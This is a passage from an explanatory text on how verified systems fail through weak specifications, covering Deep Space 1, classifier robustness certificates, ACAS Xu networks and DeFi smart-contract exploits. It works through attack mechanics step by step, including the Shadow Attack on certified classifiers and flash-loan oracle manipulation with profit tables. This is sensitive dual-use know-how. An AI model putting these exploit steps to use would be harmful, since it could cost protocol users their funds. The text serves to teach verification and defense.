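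The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on May 17, 1999. By the next morning it had met 70% of its objectives, but a command failed to execute because two of the Executive's processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. A missing critical section caused this deadlock, and the error had exactly the same form as the one in the daemon. More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed had not triggered the error, because it required very unlikely timing.

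The 1997 results were correct, but the deadlock was in a neighboring part of the program that the researchers had not modeled. They had deliberately kept the model small because the number of states grows quickly with the number of tasks. NASA regarded the verification as a feasibility study and relied on conventional tests to qualify the program for flight. It did not apply its full testing standards for flight software because the program was an experiment.

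The specification was also adequate for the code it covered. Extending the same method to the neighboring code might well have exposed the deadlock, and searching for other places where a process checks a counter and then sleeps might have exposed it with less effort. After the flight, a second team tried to diagnose the fault without talking to the people fixing it. The team identified a suspicious piece of code by reading, modeled it in Java, and found the error with Java PathFinder, a new tool that translated the model for SPIN.

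The experiment's engineers had meanwhile found the cause themselves by late afternoon on the day of the failure. They met the remaining objectives that Friday in a new six-hour run. They also wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

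## Neural networks certified against the wrong set of changes

Unlike a file system or a touchdown sensor, an image classifier has no full specification to check it against, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers instead prove a narrower property, that the classifier's output stays the same when the image is changed slightly. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. It is meant to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has designed to make a classifier go wrong, typically by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice.

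Ideally, a classifier would give the same label to any two images that look the same to a person. Specifying this formally would require a measure of distance that agrees with human judgment. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself. If the measure placed every picture of a cat closer to other pictures of cats than to anything else, and likewise for every other class, one could classify any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

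Researchers therefore use cruder distances. Each color value in an image is represented as a number from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one value, and the ℓ₂ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The specification requires the label to stay the same for every image within a chosen distance of the original. It assumes that such images look the same to people and that images farther away matter less.

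### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a precise certificate that works even for large networks. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one. The new classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. That label is the same for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

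R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each color value;
- p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A;
- p_B is the probability of the second most common label, B;
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below with probability p.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −2.326, so

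R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof is based on the classifier that an attacker could fool with the smallest change. That classifier has a flat boundary between A and B, at right angles to the direction of the change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on A's side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image to the boundary puts half of the copies on each side and ties the vote. At that distance, any other classifier with the same probabilities still gives A at least half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

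This is a pen-and-paper proof. The program has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so each certificate holds only with high probability, at a level the user sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test images. For a radius of 3, the figure was 12%.

### True certificates for wrong labels

A certified radius of 1.16 excludes some changes that nobody would notice. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Brightening each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the photograph by √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52, which is outside that radius.

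Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with the Shadow Attack, described in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attack sets no fixed limit on the distance. It searches for a change that is smooth, shifts the overall color only a little and affects red, green and blue about equally, so that parts of the picture get slightly lighter or darker. It also tries to make 400 noisy copies of the altered picture all receive the same wrong label, because smoothing gives a large certified radius when the copies agree. In one example, the classifier labeled an altered picture of a black swan as a "hook", with a large certified radius.

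The table gives the average certified radius for ordinary images and for altered, misclassified ones. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Images | σ | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
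| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images got larger radii on average, but on ImageNet the radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. To save computing time, they tried only ten wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii. They also attacked networks certified by a different method, which bounds the ℓ∞ distance. At a bound of 8/255, the smaller networks gave certified wrong labels to an average of 33% of the altered images, and certified correct labels to only 28% of ordinary images.

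All of these certificates were, as the paper puts it, "technically correct." A certificate on the altered swan guarantees that the classifier labels every image within the radius "hook". The original swan, which has a different label, lies outside that radius. The certificate is not evidence that the label is right. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and adds that certificates can help an attacker, since they show how far an image must be changed before its label can change. An attack that used this information found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

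### A certified network that missed a change of digit

Tramèr and colleagues instead changed what the picture showed while staying within the certified distance. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. One such network had a certificate for an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, it provably kept the correct label under any change within that limit.

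A limit of 0.4 allows very large changes. At 0.5, one could turn every digit into the same uniform gray rectangle, and the network would still have to tell the digits apart to be certified.

The researchers' program took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the first toward the second as far as the limit allowed. It made 100 images this way, and one of the researchers made 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

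By this standard, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones had become a different digit. The certified network gave the program's images their old label 96% of the time, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images.

The specification required a wrong answer in some cases. Once a 3 has become a 5 within the certified distance, a network can meet the specification only by continuing to output 3. Training for robustness also seems to have made networks worse at recognizing real changes. On images that had successfully been turned into another digit at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 51% of the time, while five networks hardened in various ways, some against smaller or different changes, did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

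Choosing a better limit does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A limit below 19 therefore leaves out some invisible changes, while a limit above 19 requires the network to give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image. In practice, the certificates for photographs are far too small to cause the second problem. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues list for ImageNet is 3, and a change of that size could hide only a small object.

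### What a certificate rules out

Many defenses that lacked certificates seemed to work at first, but researchers broke most of them with stronger attacks. Testing can show only that a particular attack failed. Cohen and colleagues argue that certificates offer a way out of this cycle, because no attack can succeed within the certified radius. A certificate also specifies its bound, so anyone can see that it does not cover larger changes. By contrast, the analysts of TLS 1.3 inadvertently made the assumption that hid the reflection attack.

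Publishing the bound is a good answer to the Shadow Attack, which only works outside the bound, but a weaker answer to the altered digits. The 87% figure was published as an *accuracy* under changes of up to 0.4, and it counts the original label as correct after any such change. This assumes that people would still give every changed image its original label. That assumption is false, and readers cannot tell this from the bound. Publishing the bound also does little for users who cannot picture an ℓ₂ distance of 1.16.

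Both attacks date from 2020, and researchers have since worked on specifications closer to what people care about. Rotation and blur are comparatively easy to specify because a single number, such as an angle, describes how much the image has changed. No such number exists for a change of style or background. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the change in words and certifies how far it can go before the prediction changes. For example, making a picture of a samosa more "round" eventually changes the prediction to "gyoza". The paper covers color, style, texture and background. These specifications are more relevant but harder to validate. According to the paper, there is no standard measurement for such changes, so people have to look at examples to judge whether the modeled change matches the intended one.

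*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the random noise used in smoothing with computer-generated views of the same object. In tests on radar images, this withstood attacks substantially better than ordinary smoothing with the same number of samples, but the improvement is not certified. Each sample also takes more computation to produce.

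### Certificates made false by rounding

The certificates in the attacks so far were true, but rounding can make a certificate false. Suppose a classifier's boundary is exactly 1/3 away from an image, and the computer rounds the certified radius up to 0.3334. A change of 0.33335 is inside the stated radius but can cross the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found such changes for simple linear classifiers and verified neural networks. The remedy is to keep track of the possible rounding error and always round the radius down.

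The network itself also rounds numbers as it runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines certificates based on a limit on how quickly a network's scores can change. Rounding errors can make such a certificate false only if they exceed the margin by which the image passed plus any extra margin built into the method. For ordinarily trained networks with 32-bit numbers, the errors are tiny and most images pass by a larger margin.

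Rounding is the same kind of problem as the overflow in binary search, because the proof is about real numbers and the computer does not use them. Better arithmetic fixes it, but would not have prevented the error in the network that mistook a 5 for a 3.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, also relies on a table of scores, but its instructions are to turn. The table needed over 2 GB of memory, too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of it in less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It uses the distance, angles and speeds to score five options: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

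Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these 45 prototype networks. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron outputs the larger of its input and zero. Knowing which neurons output zero would reduce the problem to linear algebra, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and considers a neuron's zero and nonzero cases separately only when it has to. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property holds. This falls slightly short of a machine-checked proof because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee soundness.

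Seven of the properties held wherever the search finished. One search ran out of time, and another found an input on which a network disagreed with the table. The researchers planned to fix this disagreement by retraining. The remaining property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided this behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, so the specification was too strict.

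The third property shows how little such a result may establish. It requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and it held in all 42 networks tested. But it covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. Under those conditions the aircraft will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally without enough vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same height, a network that satisfies the property still cannot prevent one.

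Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the instructions prevent collisions to future work. Two of them, Julian and Kochenderfer, later described the properties as "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Determining whether the instructions prevent collisions requires a closed-loop analysis, which tracks how the aircraft moves after each instruction and what instruction the network gives next in the new situation.

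Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source neural network systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, as simplified imitations of early ACAS X designs. They proved both safe as long as the aircraft's turns and accelerations stay within stated limits. For the horizontal system, they assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, returned to the 45 prototype networks and allowed the full range of speeds. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, instructions followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backward:

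1. Round each position, speed and heading to a grid, so that the networks have finitely many possible inputs.
2. Start from every possible near mid-air collision and calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations and discard any in which they would have given a different instruction.
4. Repeat until no situations are left, which proves the rounded system safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is a possible start of an encounter.
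5. Replay any such encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

The method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, the system's own aircraft was slow and the system began its turn too late. In a worse one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found a failure at 964 feet per second. With the two fixed speeds from HorizontalCAS, their proof succeeded in about a minute, so the earlier good result was probably due in part to its narrow range of speeds.

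None of this contradicts the properties proved in 2017, which concern single outputs. Random testing would rarely have found the failures. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height contained about 17 failures on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the rate was about one failure in 21 million encounters.

The vertical networks also gave unsafe instructions. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each instruction is safe and found thousands of unsafe outputs from networks trained on an imitation policy (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS networks larger than the ones Julian and Kochenderfer had proved safe (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, 2024). They used the theorem that Jeannin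 and colleagues had proved about ACAS X, and assumed that the intruder flies level. They examined eight previous instructions and found the networks safe after two and unsafe after the other six. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The single-output properties remain popular as benchmarks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests the second property on the 45 prototype networks but describes it backward, counting an output as unsafe if "clear of conflict" is the *best* option. "Clear of conflict" is presumably the right answer when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. The mistake may be only in the description, but a verification tool would check the reversed property in the same way.

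Another approach is to guarantee that the networks copy the table exactly. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS on every point of a grid and stored the table's instruction wherever a network gave a different one. The networks alone matched the table on 99.65% and 97.77% of the points, and with the stored exceptions they matched it on all of them. These tables are much smaller than the full ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa standards would require. The guarantee also makes the table the specification, so the system will reproduce any dangerous instruction the table contains.

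## Verified smart contracts and the markets they depend on

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to its code, and usually nobody can reverse a payment. Developers use smart contracts to build lending services and exchanges that run without a bank, which are known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. Because the code is fairly short and a bug can cost millions of dollars within minutes, some developers pay for formal verification.

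*Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, gives an example of what verification does well. A routine for transferring tokens reads the balances of the sender and the recipient, subtracts the amount from the first, adds it to the second, and then stores both results. The routine fails when Alice, who has 20 tokens, sends 18 to herself. It stores 2 as her new balance, then overwrites it with 38. A verifier finds the error by checking one invariant, that transfers never change the sum of all balances.

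The contract stores every number in that invariant, but lending also depends on what a token is worth, which the market determines.

### A loan against a false price

A DeFi lender cannot sue a borrower who defaults, so it requires collateral. The borrower deposits one token and may borrow another, up to some fraction of the deposit's value. If the debt later exceeds a limit, anyone may liquidate the loan by paying off debt in exchange for discounted collateral. The contract gets the collateral's value from a price oracle, which may be a company's data feed or another contract.

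One such contract is a constant-product pool, an automatic exchange that holds two tokens and accepts any trade that leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token worth one dollar) and charges no fees. The product is 2 billion, and the quoted price is 2,000,000 / 1,000 = 2,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader pays in 2,000,000 USDC, the pool then holds 4,000,000 USDC and must keep 2 billion / 4,000,000 = 500 ETH. The trader receives the other 500 ETH, and the quoted price rises to 8,000 USDC per ETH.

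A lender reads its price from this pool and allows loans of 75% of the collateral's value. The trader owns another 100 ETH, worth 200,000 USDC on other exchanges:

| Step | Pool afterward | Quoted price | Limit on a loan against 100 ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 ETH, 2,000,000 USDC | 2,000 | 150,000 |
| Buy 500 ETH from the pool | 500 ETH, 4,000,000 USDC | 8,000 | 600,000 |
| Deposit 100 ETH with the lender and borrow 600,000 USDC | 500 ETH, 4,000,000 USDC | 8,000 | 600,000 |
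| Sell 500 ETH back to the pool | 1,000 ETH, 2,000,000 USDC | 2,000 | 150,000 |

The trader gets the 2,000,000 USDC back, never repays the 600,000, and gives up collateral worth 200,000, for a profit of 400,000. The trader can borrow the initial 2,000,000 USDC through a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes or has no effect, so the loan is undone if the borrower fails to repay it.

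Suppose the lender's developers had proved that no operation on their contract can leave a borrower in breach of

debt ≤ 0.75 × collateral × oracle price.

This rule holds throughout. The trader borrows 600,000, which is exactly 0.75 × 100 × 8,000. The final step, a trade with the pool, makes the inequality false, but the rule does not cover such trades. The failure is in the environment assumption that the lender could sell the collateral at the oracle's price.

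Many lenders use an average price over time instead. A flash loan cannot move the average within its own transaction, because no time passes. If a trader raised the price from 2,000 to 8,000 and kept it there for 12 seconds, a simple 30-minute average would rise only to (12 × 8,000 + 1,788 × 2,000) / 1,800 = 2,040. In a real crash, however, the average stays above the market price for a while, so the lender accepts collateral at more than it would sell for.

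### Prices and bidders outside the proof

The oracle was not the main problem in March 2020. MakerDAO runs the contracts behind DAI, a token that users borrow against collateral and that is meant to be worth one dollar. DappHub's *k-dss* contains the formal specification of these contracts. It defines when a call to each function succeeds and when it reverts (fails and undoes its effects), and a proof tool checks these conditions against a formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine.

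If a loan had too little collateral, MakerDAO's contracts auctioned the collateral to the highest bidder. On March 12, 2020, the price of ether fell by more than 40% in a day. The network became so congested that many automated bidders failed to place bids, and a few others won ether with bids of zero DAI. MakerDAO was left several million dollars short. A proof about when a bid succeeds can hold even if an auction has only one bidder. But the auctions had to raise enough to repay the debts, which depended on bidders competing. A minimum price would have stopped bids of zero from winning, but the collateral would have stayed unsold.

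In November 2020, DAI briefly traded at about $1.30 on Coinbase Pro while it was cheaper elsewhere. Compound, another lender, took its prices from Coinbase Pro. For example, a borrower who owes 70 DAI with a limit of $75 is safe at $1.00 per DAI, but at $1.30 the debt is $91 and anyone may liquidate the loan. Liquidators took more than $80 million of collateral. A proof that Compound liquidates only loans over the limit *at the reported price* would have remained valid throughout.

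A safeguard against false prices caused the liquidations at Aave, one of the largest lenders, on March 10, 2026. Aave accepts wstETH, a token for ether that earns rewards, so its exchange rate rises slowly. Someone who could make the rate jump could borrow too much, and Aave's contracts therefore cap it:

cap = recorded rate + maximum growth since the recorded date.

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that its software tried to replace the recorded rate, which was over a year old, with the rate from a week before the update, which was 6.1% higher. But the contracts let the recorded rate rise by at most 3% every three days. The update therefore moved the date forward by more than a year but raised the rate by only 3%, from roughly 1.157 to 1.19. With one week's growth added, the cap was 1.1939, while the market rate was about 1.228, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch,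 triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave was left with no bad debt (loans with too little collateral to repay them), and its service providers arranged compensation for the borrowers.

*Post-Mortem* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, blames the off-chain software for sending an update that did not fit limits its operator knew about. It adds that a simulation would have caught the error and that outsiders cannot inspect the software. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but called the incident a narrow edge case, not a flaw in the oracle's core design. The edge-case explanation is hard to accept because this was the first update the new automated agent had ever sent.

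The contracts already checked such updates. According to LlamaRisk (2026), the new rate must not be zero or exceed the current one, among other conditions. Both conditions guard against bad records, but neither stops a rate that is 3% too low. Chaos Labs is adding a check that an update cannot put the cap below the current rate plus a margin. It is wary of automatically pausing liquidations when the price drops, because the cap must be able to fall below the live rate when someone has inflated that rate.

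*Formal Verification of Aave’s protocol-V2* (2020), by the verification firm Certora, covers version 2 of Aave, including its lending pool and debt tokens. The March 2026 liquidations were in version 3. For version 4, Certora (2026) reports a proof that user actions cannot make a healthy account unhealthy. A price update is not a user action, so even this theorem would not have ruled out the liquidations.

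Five weeks later, Aave accepted unbacked collateral. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether, and lets holders move it between blockchains. A contract on one chain destroys the tokens, and a contract on Ethereum releases the same number. The Ethereum contract cannot read data from the other chain, so it relies on verifiers to confirm that the tokens were destroyed. KelpDAO's route had only one verifier. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes how, on April 18, this verifier approved a forged message and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, although nobody had destroyed any tokens.

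According to Delphi Digital, the attacker deposited 89,567 of the tokens with Aave and borrowed ether, and other depositors rushed to withdraw. Aave's service providers estimated the bad debt at $124 million to $230 million, depending on how KelpDAO shared out the loss (Russo, *Aave Models $124M to $230M in Bad Debt From Kelp Exploit*). Morpho, which keeps its lending markets separate, had about $1 million of exposure, its chief executive told The Defiant (2026).

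Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the contract "did exactly what it was designed to do." The firm, which sells formal verification, argues for modeling the whole system, including the parts off the blockchain. The argument fits this case well, because a checker would have found the theft almost immediately in a model that allowed an attacker to control any one verifier. The difficulty is deciding to include a dishonest verifier in the model, just as the 1989 analysts of Needham–Schroeder would have had to decide to include dishonest users, which they did not.

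### Euler's missing check

An attacker took about $197 million from the lender Euler on March 13, 2023, even though no price was wrong. Jon Stephens, who runs the verification firm Veridise, traces the loss to a function called donateToReserves. It let users give part of their deposit to Euler's reserves, which reduced their collateral but not their debt. Stephens says Euler's other functions for moving funds ended by checking that the user's account was still healthy, but this one did not.

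Two ordinary features made the omission profitable. Users could borrow against their own deposits until the debt reached 95% of the collateral, and the discount for liquidators rose to 20% as an account got less healthy. A simplified version of the attack, in millions of dollars, starts with a flash loan of 20:

| Step | First account: collateral | First account: debt | Second account: collateral | Second account: debt |
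|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrow and redeposit up to the 95% limit | 400 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Donate 100 to the reserves | 300 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| The second account liquidates the first at a 20% discount | 0 | 140 | 300 | 240 |

The attacker owns both accounts. The second can pay off its debt, withdraw 60, repay the flash loan and have 40 left. Nobody will repay the 140 owed by the first account. Without the discount, the second account would have taken on 300 of debt for 300 of collateral, and the attacker would have lost the original 20.

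Certora had verified Euler's code before donateToReserves was added, so its proof did not cover the version that lost the money. DeFiSafety (2023) dates the verification to October 31, 2021, before Euler's launch that December, and records that Certora found three high-severity problems, all of which Euler fixed. Euler's developers added the function in 2022. According to a researcher quoted in The Block's *Euler returns to launch v2 modular DeFi lending protocol following 31 audits* (2024), it came with the fix for an unrelated bug the researcher had reported. CryptoPotato reported that Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its audits and that another firm had reviewed it.

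*euler-hack-poc*, anajuliabit's reconstruction of the attack, points out that the missing property was on Euler's own list of invariants. The rule was that no action may leave an account with more risk-adjusted debt than assets, but nobody had written a test for it.

Euler hired Certora again for version 2. Euler's chief executive, Michael Bentley, told The Block that Certora had proved that accounts "stay healthy under all conditions" and that this would have prevented the 2023 attack. No lender can guarantee that much, because collateral can always lose value. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* states the property more carefully, saying that a user's health should not change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do. Read literally, this would permit the donation used in the attack, because it changed a balance. The rule Certora reports for Aave version 4 would forbid it. If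 Certora proved a rule of that form for Euler, Bentley's claim that it would have prevented the attack is reasonable, but somebody would also have had to run the proof again after the 2022 upgrade.

### Balancer's rounding error

The verifier had examined the type of pool that attackers later emptied at the exchange Balancer. On November 3, 2025, the attackers took more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a number that was rounded down when it should have been rounded up.

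A trader may ask the pool for an exact amount of a token. To work out the payment, the contract first converts that amount at the token's exchange rate and drops any fraction. Suppose the rate is 1.2. A request for 9,000,004 of the smallest units converts to 10,800,004.8, and the lost 0.8 is less than a ten-millionth of the total. A request for 9 units converts to 10.8, which the contract cuts to 10, undercharging the trader by about 7%. According to a comment in the code, the effect of this rounding was "expected to be minimal."

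That is true of a full pool, so the attackers emptied one first:

1. They exchanged a large number of the pool's own shares for its tokens. They did not need to own these shares, because Balancer lets a trader owe them temporarily.
2. With very little left in the pool, they made swaps in which the rounding error was large. This reduced the value of the pool, and therefore of each share.
3. They bought back the shares they owed at the lower price and kept the difference.

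Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists the composable stable pool, the type attacked in 2025, among the contracts Certora verified between June and September 2022. According to Certora, the main results were that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded supply, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Neither result limits what happens in a swap. If a pool has 1,000 shares and assets worth $1,000, and underpriced swaps remove $100, each share is then worth 90 cents. The pool still has 1,000 shares and nobody has created any, so both results hold.

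Certora conceded that the properties "were not strong enough" and named two that would have exposed the error: swapping a token for another and back never returns more than the original amount, and no operation reduces the value of a share. OpenZeppelin had also audited Balancer, but said it reviewed versions from before the flaw (Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2025). Trail of Bits concluded that the traditional rule of rounding in the protocol's favor no longer covers every case and that developers need to document and test a full set of invariants.

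### A famous invariant that was false

A written invariant must also be checked against the code. MakerDAO's developers had long relied on the "Fundamental Equation of DAI", which states that the total DAI in existence equals the total debt. Barry and Kirstein describe in *When Invariants Aren't* how they tried to prove the equation with Certora's tool and found that it could fail.

To charge interest without updating every loan, the contract stores a base amount of debt for each type of collateral and multiplies it by a growing rate. After two years at 5% the rate is 1.05² = 1.1025, so a new loan of 110.25 DAI adds 100 to the base. The equation is

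total DAI = unbacked debt + Σ (base debt × rate),

where the sum runs over the types of collateral. Suppose there is one type, with a base of 100 and a rate of 1, and no unbacked debt:

| Action | Total DAI | Base × rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| *fold* lowers the rate to 0 and adjusts the total | 0 | 100 × 0 = 0 |
| *init* sets the rate back to 1 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 |

The function *init* is for new types of collateral. It treats a type as new if its rate is zero, without checking that its base is also zero. No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusts can call these functions, and governance could do worse damage in other ways.

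People had known the equation since at least 2018 and thought it could be proved. The earlier proofs dealt with one function at a time, and an accurate specification of *init* does not cover whether someone has called *fold* first. Nobody had proved the equation itself, so no proved theorem turned out to be false.

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that a fuzzer found the same violation within minutes on a laptop, and that the company had trouble finding public examples of bugs that only formal verification had uncovered. This is a fair criticism of how much effort proofs take, but the company's engineers already knew which equation to test, and a fuzzer needs a written invariant as much as a prover does.

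The invariant itself can also be wrong. CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes how the security firm tested a specification for a Move contract by deliberately putting a bug into the code. The prover accepted the broken version because the specification was faulty. Certora has since added this kind of test to its own tool, using a program described in *Gambit* that generates faulty versions automatically. Hardware engineers have long had a similar problem with vacuous specifications.

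### Putting profit into the specification

Sagiv and colleagues recommend a property that directly targets attackers' profit: nobody should gain by taking an action and immediately reversing it, such as swapping back and forth or depositing and withdrawing. Because the trader ends with the same token they started with, the verifier can measure the gain without using prices. The property is well suited to catching Balancer's error.

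It does not catch the attack on the lender in the worked example. The trader pays 2,000,000 USDC for 500 ETH and gets exactly 2,000,000 back, so the pool passes. The lender follows its collateral rule, so it passes too. The 400,000 profit appears only when one person uses both contracts in turn. To rule out that profit, a specification would have to cover both contracts together and value the ether at a price the trader cannot move, which again requires an assumption about the market.

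Some recent proofs cover combinations of operations, though only within a single protocol. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) presents invariants for the lender Suilend that hold across every sequence of its operations, including liquidations. A dissertation by Barbosa adds a liquidations module and a system-wide invariant to MakerDAO's high-level specification.

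Automatic provers often run out of time on pricing formulas because these multiply and divide variables. Sagiv and colleagues replace a difficult function with a few axioms about it, for example that a larger input gives a larger output. In one case this cut the number of nonlinear operations from about 90 to 3, and the prover took 36 minutes to verify a rule that had previously timed out. They argue that the method cannot hide a bug as long as the real function satisfies the axioms for every input.

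After the Balancer attack, Certora warned that replacing the pool's mathematics in this way can hide small rounding errors. Both statements can be true, because an axiom that holds for exact arithmetic may be false for code that rounds. For Balancer's next version, Certora proved the round-trip property only for a simplified pool, because the full contract was too complex for its prover. It used tests for calculations it could not prove safe from end to end.

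## How often specifications accept wrong programs

Known failures are a poor guide to how common weak specifications are, because people usually examine a specification closely only after something has gone wrong. Testing every specification in a collection gives a better estimate. Several research groups have recently done this, mostly with small programs, and researchers at IBM made a rougher estimate for hardware in the 1990s.

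A machine can run such tests only if "weak" has an exact meaning. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define it for routines whose output depends only on their input. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. For each input x, the set of outputs that the specification allows is

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

Considering only inputs that satisfy P, the specification is

- strong if A(x) always has exactly one member;
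- weak if A(x) has more than one member for some x;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some x, so that no program can meet it;
- vacuous if no input satisfies P in the first place.

For the input [3, 1], the set A(x) is infinite under the specification that fake_sort met, but contains only [1, 3] under the textbook specification of sorting.

The definition measures ambiguity, which is not quite the same as accepting unwanted behavior. A specification that lets a route planner return any of several equally short routes counts as weak under this definition, even if its writers left the choice open on purpose. Conversely, a specification that requires a list to be sorted in descending order is strong, but wrong for someone who needs ascending order.

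### Finding a second program or ruling one out

To show that a specification is weak, one can look for a second program that meets it and behaves differently. Mutation testing automates the search:

1. Make a small change to the program, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus with a minus.
2. Run the verifier on the changed program, leaving the specification as it was.
3. If the changed program verifies, run both versions on inputs that satisfy the precondition.
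4. If their outputs differ on any input, A(x) has at least two members for that input.

Step 3 is necessary because many changes don't affect what the program does. In a loop that counts up from 0 by one, replacing the condition i < n with i ≠ n gives the same result for any n that is not negative. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar method by hand when they disabled IronFleet's check for repeated requests and found that the server still verified.

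To show that a specification is strong, one calls the routine twice on the same input and asks the verifier to prove that the results are equal. The verifier may use only the specification, not the code, so it has to prove that

for all x, y and y′, if P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) hold, then y = y′.

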